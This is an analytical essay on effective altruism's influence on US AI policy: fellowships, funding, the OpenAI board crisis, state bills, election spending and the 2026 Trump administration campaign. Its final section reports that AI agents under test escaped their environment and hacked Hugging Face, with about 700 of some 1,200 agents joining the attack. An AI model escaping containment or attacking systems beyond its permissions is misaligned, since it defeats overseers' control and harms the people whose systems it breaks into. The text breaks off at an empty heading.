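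### Open Philanthropy's fellows

The three senators leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and in spring 2023 it gave $15.5 million to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the government. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been CSET's founding director and had just joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

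Bordelon and the people he quoted made three separate complaints, which later critics often ran together:

- **Fraud by association.** Bordelon introduced effective altruism as a movement made famous by Bankman-Fried, though he reported no link between FTX and the fellows.
- **Undisclosed influence.** David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon masked their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies.
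- **A mistaken view of AI risk.** Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a fixation on extinction would produce bad laws and distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy.

Of the criticisms of effective altruists in AI policy disputes, only the association with fraud comes from FTX. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET began in 2019, and critics would have objected to them whatever happened to Bankman-Fried. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, compared the fellowships to the Washington network of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had nothing to do with the fraud. Torres attacked longtermists' ideas about the future two months before FTX failed. The complaint about influence might even have been stronger if Bankman-Fried had been honest, because he was one of the largest political donors of 2022 and would have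 had far more to spend.

Horizon and its funder replied that they were doing ordinary philanthropy. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay for staff on loan to the government, and TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund congressional technology fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that it did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their views on AI risk. The network's critics agreed that Congress badly needed people who understood the technology.

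The record since then partly supports Zwetsloot. By November 2025, when the Washington Examiner published the critical report *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats. Some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. But Open Philanthropy said in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also welcomed a range of ideologies, so this did not amount to a test of belief, but "no screening" seems too simple a description.

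The other defence is that industry spends heavily on lobbying too. Clients hired 3,410 lobbyists on AI issues in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2022, according to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*. That total counts each lobbyist once per client, and there were 2,136 individual lobbyists. In the last quarter of 2023, two AI safety non-profits spent close to $100,000 each on lobbying, as Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, a newsletter essay, fairly criticised him for not comparing these sums with what companies spend. But registered lobbying is a misleading measure of Open Philanthropy's influence, since the $97 million for CSET paid for research and expertise instead.

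Neither defence addresses the objection about disclosure. A senator who takes advice from a fellow should know who pays the fellow's salary and what else that donor has invested in, even if other donors and companies do the same. Much of this was public, and Bordelon found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. Other work was less open. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Bordelon called a well-known effective altruist, emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to an outside network of policy groups and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal wasn't final. That may be true, but Alstott said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff.

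Policymakers still listened to the network despite the label. Schumer said in October that Congress couldn't take the chance that warnings of catastrophe were right. Seventeen days after Bordelon's article, Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. RAND had a key role in drafting the order, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), which summarises another Politico investigation.

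Politico's feature on effective altruists in Washington from the end of 2023, republished as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, has clearer evidence of spillover. Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety at Delft University of Technology, told Politico that he no longer wanted to describe his work as "AI safety" because effective altruists had taken over the discussion and the term was now "tainted". A biosecurity researcher, who stayed anonymous for fear of the movement's funders, called its arrival "an epic infiltration". Anonymous critics are hard to assess, but it is a bad sign for a field if people think they will lose their grants for criticising its main donor.

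Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, answered the complaint about risk by pointing out that people had also called its work on pandemics speculative before COVID. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the movement, said effective altruists sincerely believed what they were saying. Representative Ted Lieu told Politico he thought people warning of existential threats believed their own warnings, but he wondered why so few of them also asked him to regulate biased facial recognition.

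### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he had his job back within five days. Many people in Silicon Valley blamed effective altruism for the dismissal. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who had invested in OpenAI, called effective altruism the directors' religion and accused them of endangering the benefits of AI.

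Two of the four directors who removed Altman had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner worked at CSET and had previously been at Open Philanthropy. Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA. The other two, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, were not known as effective altruists, though D'Angelo sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana.

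Shared philosophy is a poor explanation for what the four directors did, because a board without one could also object to being misled. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, denied that they had acted over a specific disagreement about safety. A law firm's review for OpenAI in March 2024 concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund or given it advance notice of ChatGPT's release. She also said that he had misinformed the board about safety processes, so safety did matter to the directors.

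The episode still hurt the movement, because the directors said little in public for months and Khosla's explanation took the place of theirs. Critics accused effective altruists of being willing to wreck a successful company over imaginary dangers, which is the complaint about a mistaken view of risk, not the one about fraud. Wikipedia traffic is a rough indication of how many people noticed, and according to a participant in *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, the movement's page seems to have drawn more interest during the board crisis than during the Trump administration's later campaign.

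OpenAI's governance depended on the outcome, though no law did. Toner and McCauley left the board, which was meant to restrain the company, and investors and staff had shown that they could reverse a board decision.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

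SB 1047 was linked to effective altruism only indirectly, but the link was easy to find. One of the bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Some technology investors and commentators therefore presented the bill as an effective altruist project. Other opponents made arguments that didn't rely on this label. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrated harms. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, while Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

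The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He had earlier said he was worried about a chilling effect on the industry. He didn't mention effective altruism in his veto message. His stated reasons may not have been his real ones, but the companies' opposition and the industry's importance to California's economy are enough to explain the veto.

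Newsom's later conduct is also evidence that the label was not the main cause of the veto. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The movement's critics saw its influence in that law too, and the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, later complained that the "EA network" was copying it in other states. But SB 53 dropped the vetoed bill's compulsory audits and liability for catastrophes, and the industry opposed it less strongly.

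By 2024, technology companies were also lobbying Congress. Politico described a campaign against rules for the most advanced models. IBM and Meta led it, with help from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Lieu, who had said in 2023 that such systems "freaked" him out, now wanted somebody to explain what threat a law would stop. His quoted reasons for doubt did not include the movement's money or its link to Bankman-Fried.

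### RAND and Anthropic as targets

Senator Ted Cruz used the funding ties to attack Biden's order while Republicans were out of power. In a letter to Matheny, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he demanded records of RAND's role in drafting the order and called McCauley an "effective altruism advocate". He also alleged that RAND had helped the administration censor social media, and noted that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had given Congress.

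That was a fair basis for questions, but Cruz got some facts about the funding wrong. He described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic, when it was mostly spending Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. He also said that its $16 million for RAND was for work on AI risk, but Bordelon had reported that $10 million of it was for biosecurity.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That September, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* presented Matheny as a threat to Trump's AI plans and a leader of effective altruism. An unnamed former defence official accused him of placing "doomsayers" throughout the government. Matheny had given the accusation some support in 2017, when he told an effective altruist audience that they should take government jobs and that even fairly junior ones could bring great influence. Planning careers in public service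 is normal, and he gave the advice openly, but critics can fairly point out that he was encouraging members of a movement to seek government posts to advance its goals.

RAND replied that Matheny had no role in Biden's order, though its researchers had given technical advice on it. It also said that existential threat was "not the lens" through which it approached AI. Matheny was still running RAND in April 2026, when the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) examined his time in the White House. He had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, who worked on the limits on advanced chip sales to China that Anthropic later supported. The federal government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, so the donor wasn't paying for him, although it did pay for Horizon's fellows. The newspaper cautioned that donors often support people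 who already agree with them.

In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to serve the companies they cover. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had published an essay about his fear of systems that nobody fully understands. Sacks's post didn't mention effective altruism, and the accusation doesn't depend on it, since any company might exaggerate a danger to burden its rivals.

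In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the real dispute was about how capable AI would become. A company can sincerely believe in a rule and also profit from it, so sincerity doesn't rule out regulatory capture. The evidence for capture is mixed. Altman asked Congress to require licences in 2023, whereas Clark opposed them because they looked like "picking winners". Open Philanthropy argued that rules aimed at the largest models would help small companies by exempting them. Critics answered that only rich companies could afford a licence. Both could be right, depending on where lawmakers put the threshold.

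A few weeks later Sacks combined all three complaints. He blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and cited research by Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a small group of donors, as Fortune (2025) reported. Her list put Bankman-Fried next to Moskovitz. The Future Fund's roughly $32 million for AI safety would be about 3 per cent of that total, so Bankman-Fried's name matters much more to the accusation than his grants did to the field. FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic, which links the company directly to the fraud. But Anthropic did not take part in it, and the bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024 to help repay customers.

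### Rival money in the 2026 elections

By then both sides were preparing to spend on elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started in August 2025 with $100 million. According to Fortune (2025), it planned to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those who would hold the industry back. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded a rival called Public First. Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $20 million in February 2026. Critics saw the donation as tying Public First to effective altruism, although Anthropic's chief executive rejects the label.

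The groups' best-known fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. By April 2026, the AI industry had spent more than $2.4 million against him, and its committees had won nearly all the races they had entered (Shaw, 2026). Yet when CNBC asked whether Leading the Future opposed state laws, Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, cited its support for the RAISE Act. CNBC found that both groups accept some regulation and differ most over whether a federal standard should override state laws.

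Election results like these tell us little about the effective altruist label. Five AI-related committees had together spent more than $44 million on the midterms, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*. Millions of dollars of hostile advertising is enough to explain a candidate's loss, and voters also care about rent, the other candidates and the president. Very few of them would have recognised the term "effective altruism" when Rethink Priorities last asked in 2025.

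The industry's side also had a disclosure problem. Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to Leading the Future, was behind offers to pay lifestyle influencers $5,000 a video to talk about competition with China without telling viewers who was paying, according to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter that cites reporting by Wired. The group's director, Nathan Leamer, had meanwhile complained to the New York Post about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism", in an article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. This doesn't excuse secret funding on the other side, but it suggests that some people who complain about hidden money mainly dislike what the money is for.

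### Humans First and the $5.9 billion

Humans First tried to unite left and right against the technology companies. In March 2026 it held a meeting in New York with an associate of Steve Bannon and a veteran of the left-wing Sunrise Movement. A month later it became a purely conservative group under Amy Kremer, an organiser of the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed its letter asking Trump to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release.

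The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that Humans First had grown out of a project at the Center for AI Safety and that "its early funding" came from Open Philanthropy, which could mean the Center's funding or the new group's. Kremer said that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not given to the Center for several years, and that the group was independent before she joined. She also said that she didn't know who he was, so her account is weak evidence of when he stopped giving. The member who started the forum discussion reported that Sacks, relying on the article in The Dossier, called the group a "censorship power play" by effective altruists.

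The origin is therefore real, but it is unproven that effective altruists are in control. Kremer said she joined because of stories about chatbots manipulating children, and Bannon's circle has its own reasons to dislike technology billionaires.

The Washington Examiner also repeated a claim by the Bull Moose Project that the movement's spending came to $5.9 billion over six years, and itself wrote that effective altruists had spent billions trying to shape the debate about AI. The group's own summary doesn't support that. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, published in late April 2026, adds the $5.9 billion that a group of donors has "deployed" to $37.8 billion in future pledges, mostly from people connected with Anthropic. It says that the donors' political giving exceeded $611 million, which is about a tenth of the money already spent:

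611 ÷ 5,900 ≈ 0.10

The largest item in the summary, apparently two-thirds of the total, is $3.9 billion in grants by Coefficient Giving. Most of those grants had nothing to do with AI policy. *Coefficient Giving*, an encyclopaedia entry, lists global health, scientific research, pandemics and farm animals among the funder's causes. Longterm Wiki, a less reliable source, puts AI safety at about 12 per cent of its giving since 2017. At that rate, about $470 million of the $3.9 billion would have gone to AI safety, and much of that would have paid for technical research instead of lobbying.

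The list of donors also inflates the figure. It includes Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and AI enthusiast, and Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who sits on Anthropic's board. Both are large Democratic donors, so counting them makes ordinary party donations look like spending by an AI safety movement. The years the figure covers are also unclear. Coefficient Giving had made more than $4 billion in grants by June 2025, according to the encyclopaedia entry, while Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* gives a total of $7 billion.

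Buzzetti goes further in the group's press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, claiming that the whole $6 billion supported Democrats and left-wing causes, even though that total includes money for malaria nets. He also says that 99.8 per cent of political donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees went to Democrats, while the summary applies the same percentage to the much larger group of donors. The political donations do lean heavily towards Democrats, and by the group's count all of Moskovitz's $135 million went to them. Republicans have a legitimate interest in knowing this, and they can show it without citing the $5.9 billion.

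### What became of the policies

People used the label against policies that succeeded as well as ones that failed. Biden's order took effect despite the reporting on RAND, and lasted until a president from the other party revoked it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law, but SB 1047 and federal licensing did not. Large companies lobbied against both failed proposals, and lawmakers and lobbyists quoted in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* credited the industry's lobbying with the lack of federal legislation. Separating the label's effect from the lobbying's would require two similar proposals that faced similar lobbying, only one of which had ties to effective altruism, and there is no such pair among these cases.

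The Trump administration adopted some of the ideas that critics had associated with the movement. By May 2026 it had embraced government testing of advanced models, which Fortune (2026) reported as a reversal. Officials spoke less about existential danger than about cyberattacks and competition with other countries, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how well AI could find weaknesses in software. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put export controls on Anthropic that in effect created a licensing regime, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Alstott had quietly circulated the idea of licensing three years earlier. The movement's warnings had not persuaded officials, but a demonstrated danger did, and they did not have to accept effective altruists' reasoning to arrive at similar policies.

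Association seems to have mattered more for who got a job. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. The White House forced him out after four days, partly because of his time at Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Neither account mentions effective altruism. By then Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. That dispute gave officials a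 more immediate reason to distrust Anthropic's former staff than a philosophy some of them might share.

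## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism, September to November 2026

Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism by name in September 2026 in response to calls from inside the AI industry to slow down. Those calls had grown since July, after AI systems broke into another company's computers.

### From a hack to a slogan

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, dates the disclosure to 21 July. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open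 letter asking the government to slow down automated AI development. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of the attack on 26 August.

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. He wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his post drew more than 170 million views. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged the government and AI companies to coordinate to limit the speed of development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him within hours. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* dates Coxon's post to 8 September. Singer puts the resignation three days before Amodei's essay, which would make it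 9 September.

Futrelle (2026) reports in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, an article for The Nation, that Trump responded on Monday 14 September, after the essay had sent chip stocks down. Trump compared AI risk to other supposed hoaxes, including global warming and the Russia investigation, and wrote of "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that on the same day Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over".

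By 15 September an official X account called "Department of War CTO" had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" with a picture of Trump. News reports generally attributed the post to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Mother Jones (2026) had traced the account more specifically to the department's research and engineering office in June, after the account promoted quantum computing with references to the QAnon conspiracy theory. Given those earlier posts, the slogan is weak evidence of a considered policy.

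By 17 September, Gold (2026) was reporting in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon's research and engineering office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had mocked "defective altruism" earlier in the year, during his dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

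### Who wrote the memo

The memo with the line about "shrimp over families" began circulating inside the White House in the week of 21 September. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy but did not name the adviser. AFP later called the document "a White House memo", and Singer called it an internal memo. Both descriptions make it sound more official than it was, although the adviser wrote it with Trump in mind.

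The adviser accused effective altruists of building "the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting foreigners before citizens, hypothetical future people before the living, and possible machine minds before Americans. The memo named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network, which exaggerates his role, since MacAskill and Ord founded its main organisations. It also called his family and professional ties "the Anthropic knot". Those ties are real, and The Standard's *Effective Altruism* notes that Amodei once shared a home with Karnofsky, who is now his brother-in-law.

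The memo mentioned Bankman-Fried, but the adviser did not connect him with its main complaints, including those about abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds. Unlike the critics of November 2022, Trump's allies objected to the movement's values and its warnings about AI rather than accusing effective altruists of dishonesty with money.

A second document, whose authors are unknown, reached the White House before Amodei's dinner with Trump on 27 September. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) reports that it was not an internal White House document. It imitated Trump's style of posting ("WRONG!") and portrayed Amodei as a Democrat with a long record of attacking the president. In Curi's account, the case against him was based on loyalty and party and did not mention effective altruism.

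### The conservative case

The best conservative argument against effective altruism is that a government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners, just as parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. Effective altruists treat impartiality as a principle. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* argues that they therefore put usefulness above ordinary duties to family, God, country and truth. The Economist's leader, reprinted by Hindustan Times, observes more mildly that the movement's calculations downplay rules such as looking after one's family.

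The shrimp line also has a basis in what some effective altruists believe. DataRepublican, a right-wing critic, explains that people farm and kill between 400 billion and a trillion shrimp a year. If shrimp can suffer even slightly, their combined suffering could matter a great deal. DataRepublican also cites a Rethink Priorities study that compared the "moral weight" of different species, but acknowledges that the researchers did not intend the numbers as exchange rates between animals and people.

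But "shrimp over families" is a misleading description of the movement. Someone can think shrimp welfare is neglected without wanting any family to suffer for it, and global health has received far more of the movement's money than AI or animals. The complaint also doesn't apply to preventing an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone, because someone who cares only about American families has reason to prevent that too.

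David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that groups linked to effective altruism wanted regulation that would handicap the United States, and that their ultimate aim was "Global AI Governance", which he called a "massive power grab". His argument is strong on two points, since a slowdown in one country could hand the lead to another, and a few donors pay for much of the research behind the warnings. He is also right that the people giving the warnings want international rules. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that they supported international safeguards, as Yáñez-Richards reported. Whether such rules would be a power grab depends on who wrote them and who could repeal them, which Sacks's slogan doesn't address.

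Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, wrote on X that the obsession with AI safety increasingly resembled Marxism-Leninism. The comparison has some force as a warning that a small group convinced it has foreseen a catastrophe may feel entitled to decide for everyone else. It applies much less well to people who ask elected legislators to pass a law. Palantir sells software to the military, so Sankar is not a neutral judge of proposals to restrict military AI.

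Conservatives had partisan reasons for suspicion too. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which about 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left. Critics could dismiss even Republican supporters of AI regulation, because in May the Washington Examiner had reported a claim that the movement hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". That accusation is very hard to disprove, because critics can count support from either party as evidence for it.

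### The Stanford Review's network

The Stanford Review made the critics' case in the most detail. It claimed that effective altruists carried out a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-imposed slowdown, using the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to gain influence over the debate.

Its best evidence concerns Coxon's publicity. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes. One belonged to the general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group that had supported the employees' letter, and another to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has long warned about AI. Coxon almost certainly arranged the publicity in advance, but that is sensible for anyone who wants a resignation to be noticed and doesn't suggest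 that Amodei knew. Coxon also accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", which would be a strange message for a campaign run from Anthropic's circle.

The Review's claims about who belongs to the network vary in quality:

- Page Hedley leads Guidelight AI Standards, which also supported the letter. The Review reports that he has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015, spoke at EA Global in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. If those details are right, his tie to the movement is strong. The Review adds that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but the fund collapsed more than a year before he joined.
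- Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which the Review says "fellow effective altruist" Jason Crawford founded. Crawford did found it, but he is best known as a leader of the progress movement, which champions technological and economic growth. He has written on the effective altruists' forum about where the two movements disagree. The label is probably wrong, and without it Adler's old job isn't a link to effective altruism.
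- Adler also donated to a political committee whose money came mostly from Anthropic through Public First. This shows which side he supports in AI policy, but not why.
- Encode AI receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The Review says that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded and leads both. He is the fund's main donor, so the claim is roughly right about the fund. It is wrong about the institute, which he founded with several others, including the physicist Max Tegmark, its long-time president.
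- METR's founder, Beth Barnes, started an effective altruism society at Exeter, and METR grew out of an organisation founded by Paul Christiano. The Review says that Christiano once lived with Amodei. Open Philanthropy disclosed that living arrangement itself in 2017, when it made its grant to OpenAI.
- Two of the investigation's three authors, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, reportedly worked for the movement's largest funder or for research groups it supported. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, "worked with" 80,000 Hours, a phrase loose enough to cover his appearance on its podcast.
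- Lieu and Obernolte both accepted donations from Anthropic. Companies cannot legally give to candidates for Congress, so such totals combine gifts from employees and company-linked committees. Obernolte was also revising an existing proposal, which makes the two-day gap after the disclosure less suspicious.

The Review also reports who once dated whom, which has no bearing on whether a technical investigation is accurate. Readers have only the Review's own claims as evidence for many of the jobs and forum accounts.

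These ties mean that METR and Redwood, though independent of OpenAI, were not independent of the AI safety movement, and anyone citing their investigation should say so. The ties don't show that the findings were wrong, and OpenAI itself had disclosed the attack and published its own report. The Review says that more than 1,200 agents conspired to escape, but METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 had joined the attack.

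Nor do the ties show a plot. Effective altruists paid for much of AI safety's growth, so almost any group in the field will have some connection to them. Suppose that nine in ten such groups would have a connection if they were conspiring, and nine in ten would have one if they weren't. Finding a connection then changes the odds of a conspiracy by a factor of:

0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1

It doesn't change them at all. The Review would need evidence that is more likely with a conspiracy than without one, such as messages planning the campaign before the attack.

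The same caution applies to claims about the other side. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Model Republic found conservative commentators attacking an obscure AI bill with the same metaphors and false claims. It suspects that somebody paid them, and cites an earlier case in which a company paid influencers to criticise limits on buying soft drinks with food aid. Copied wording is better evidence of coordination than shared friends, but it doesn't prove payment.

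### Critics on the left, and the replies

Left-wing writers criticised effective altruism but rejected Trump's reasons for attacking it. In The Nation, Futrelle attributed the president's anger to his fear of a falling stock market, but called the movement's excesses "far worse" than a weakness for predictions of doom. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the philosophy gives rich people moral cover, because they can use it to present the pursuit of wealth as a step towards a better world. Its main example is Bankman-Fried, though it grants that effective altruists with some humility often fund worthy projects.

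The two groups of critics describe effective altruism in almost opposite ways. Breitbart portrayed it as a project of "far-left" billionaires, while The New Republic listed Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, both prominent on the right, among those who had embraced or funded parts of it. Both groups distrust very rich people who use their money to shape public decisions. Some Democrats in the technology industry also dislike the movement. One Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that its beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

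In his reply, Singer contrasted the lives saved by the movement's donations with the deaths he attributed to the administration's cuts in foreign aid. In one article he credited $1.4 billion in donations with saving an expected 340,000 lives, but in the other he gave $2.6 billion for the same number. He also argued that events had proved effective altruists right about AI, because they had warned years earlier that AI systems might not do what people wanted. The hacks of 2026 support him on that point, although an agent that breaks into a company's computers is far less dangerous than one that could end humanity.

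Singer answered the insult about shrimp much better than the complaint about influence. He did not discuss the funding ties between advocates, researchers and Anthropic, which were the critics' most reasonable objection.

The Economist accused the movement's enemies of attacking the people instead of the argument. In an editorial, it praised effective altruists for predicting rapid progress in AI but blamed them for speeding it up by helping to start competing companies, and called the movement "admirable, but dangerous". Speaking for CEA, Robinson responded with conciliatory remarks to AFP instead of a counter-attack. Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can told the agency that the movement was now large enough to influence the world and "that's getting noticed", according to Khaleej Times.

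### What happened to AI safety proposals

Public concern about AI was high that autumn. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and Singer cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than two thirds were concerned about how fast AI was developing. The newsletter thezvi, whose author favours AI safety, reports another poll in which nearly 80 per cent wanted to slow or stop AI development. It also quotes the Democratic pollster David Shor, who found that 64 per cent of voters thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival and 80 per cent thought it likely to cause widespread job losses. Large majorities of both parties' voters wanted immediate government action, even after reading about the risk from China.

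This concern had limited political influence. Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, but it still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. Politicians may therefore lose very few votes by ignoring a large majority's view on AI.

Members of Congress nevertheless wanted to hear the warnings. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book on AI and extinction with Eliezer Yudkowsky, used to struggle to get their attention. When he went to meet one representative in September, about six came by, asking questions such as how much time was left. After the attacks on effective altruism began, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. The witnesses included METR's president and Kokotajlo, both from the network The Stanford Review had described. An observer sympathetic to AI safety wrote that every senator there seemed to want new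 legislation and tougher liability for developers, and that one asked whether to ban AI systems from improving themselves. Senators who attended such a hearing were probably more worried about AI than their colleagues.

California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies. The FTC's investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so it was not a response to Coxon or the campaign against effective altruists.

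On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Congress had passed neither of the July bills by early October.

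Binding AI rules survived in the states, although the administration had been trying to stop most state regulation of AI (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). In March it asked Congress, in its policy framework, to override state AI laws (Smith, 2026, *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*). New York's RAISE Act was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to register from November (WXXI News, 2026, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*).

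The midterm elections of 3 November are a poor test of the campaign. Voters cared more about many other issues, and Singer, citing The Economist's tracker, put Trump's net approval at minus 26 points two weeks before the vote. A Republican defeat would have had many likelier causes than a quarrel over a philosophy few voters knew. On 9 November, AFP was still describing "bitter criticism" from the administration.

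### Did the campaign work?

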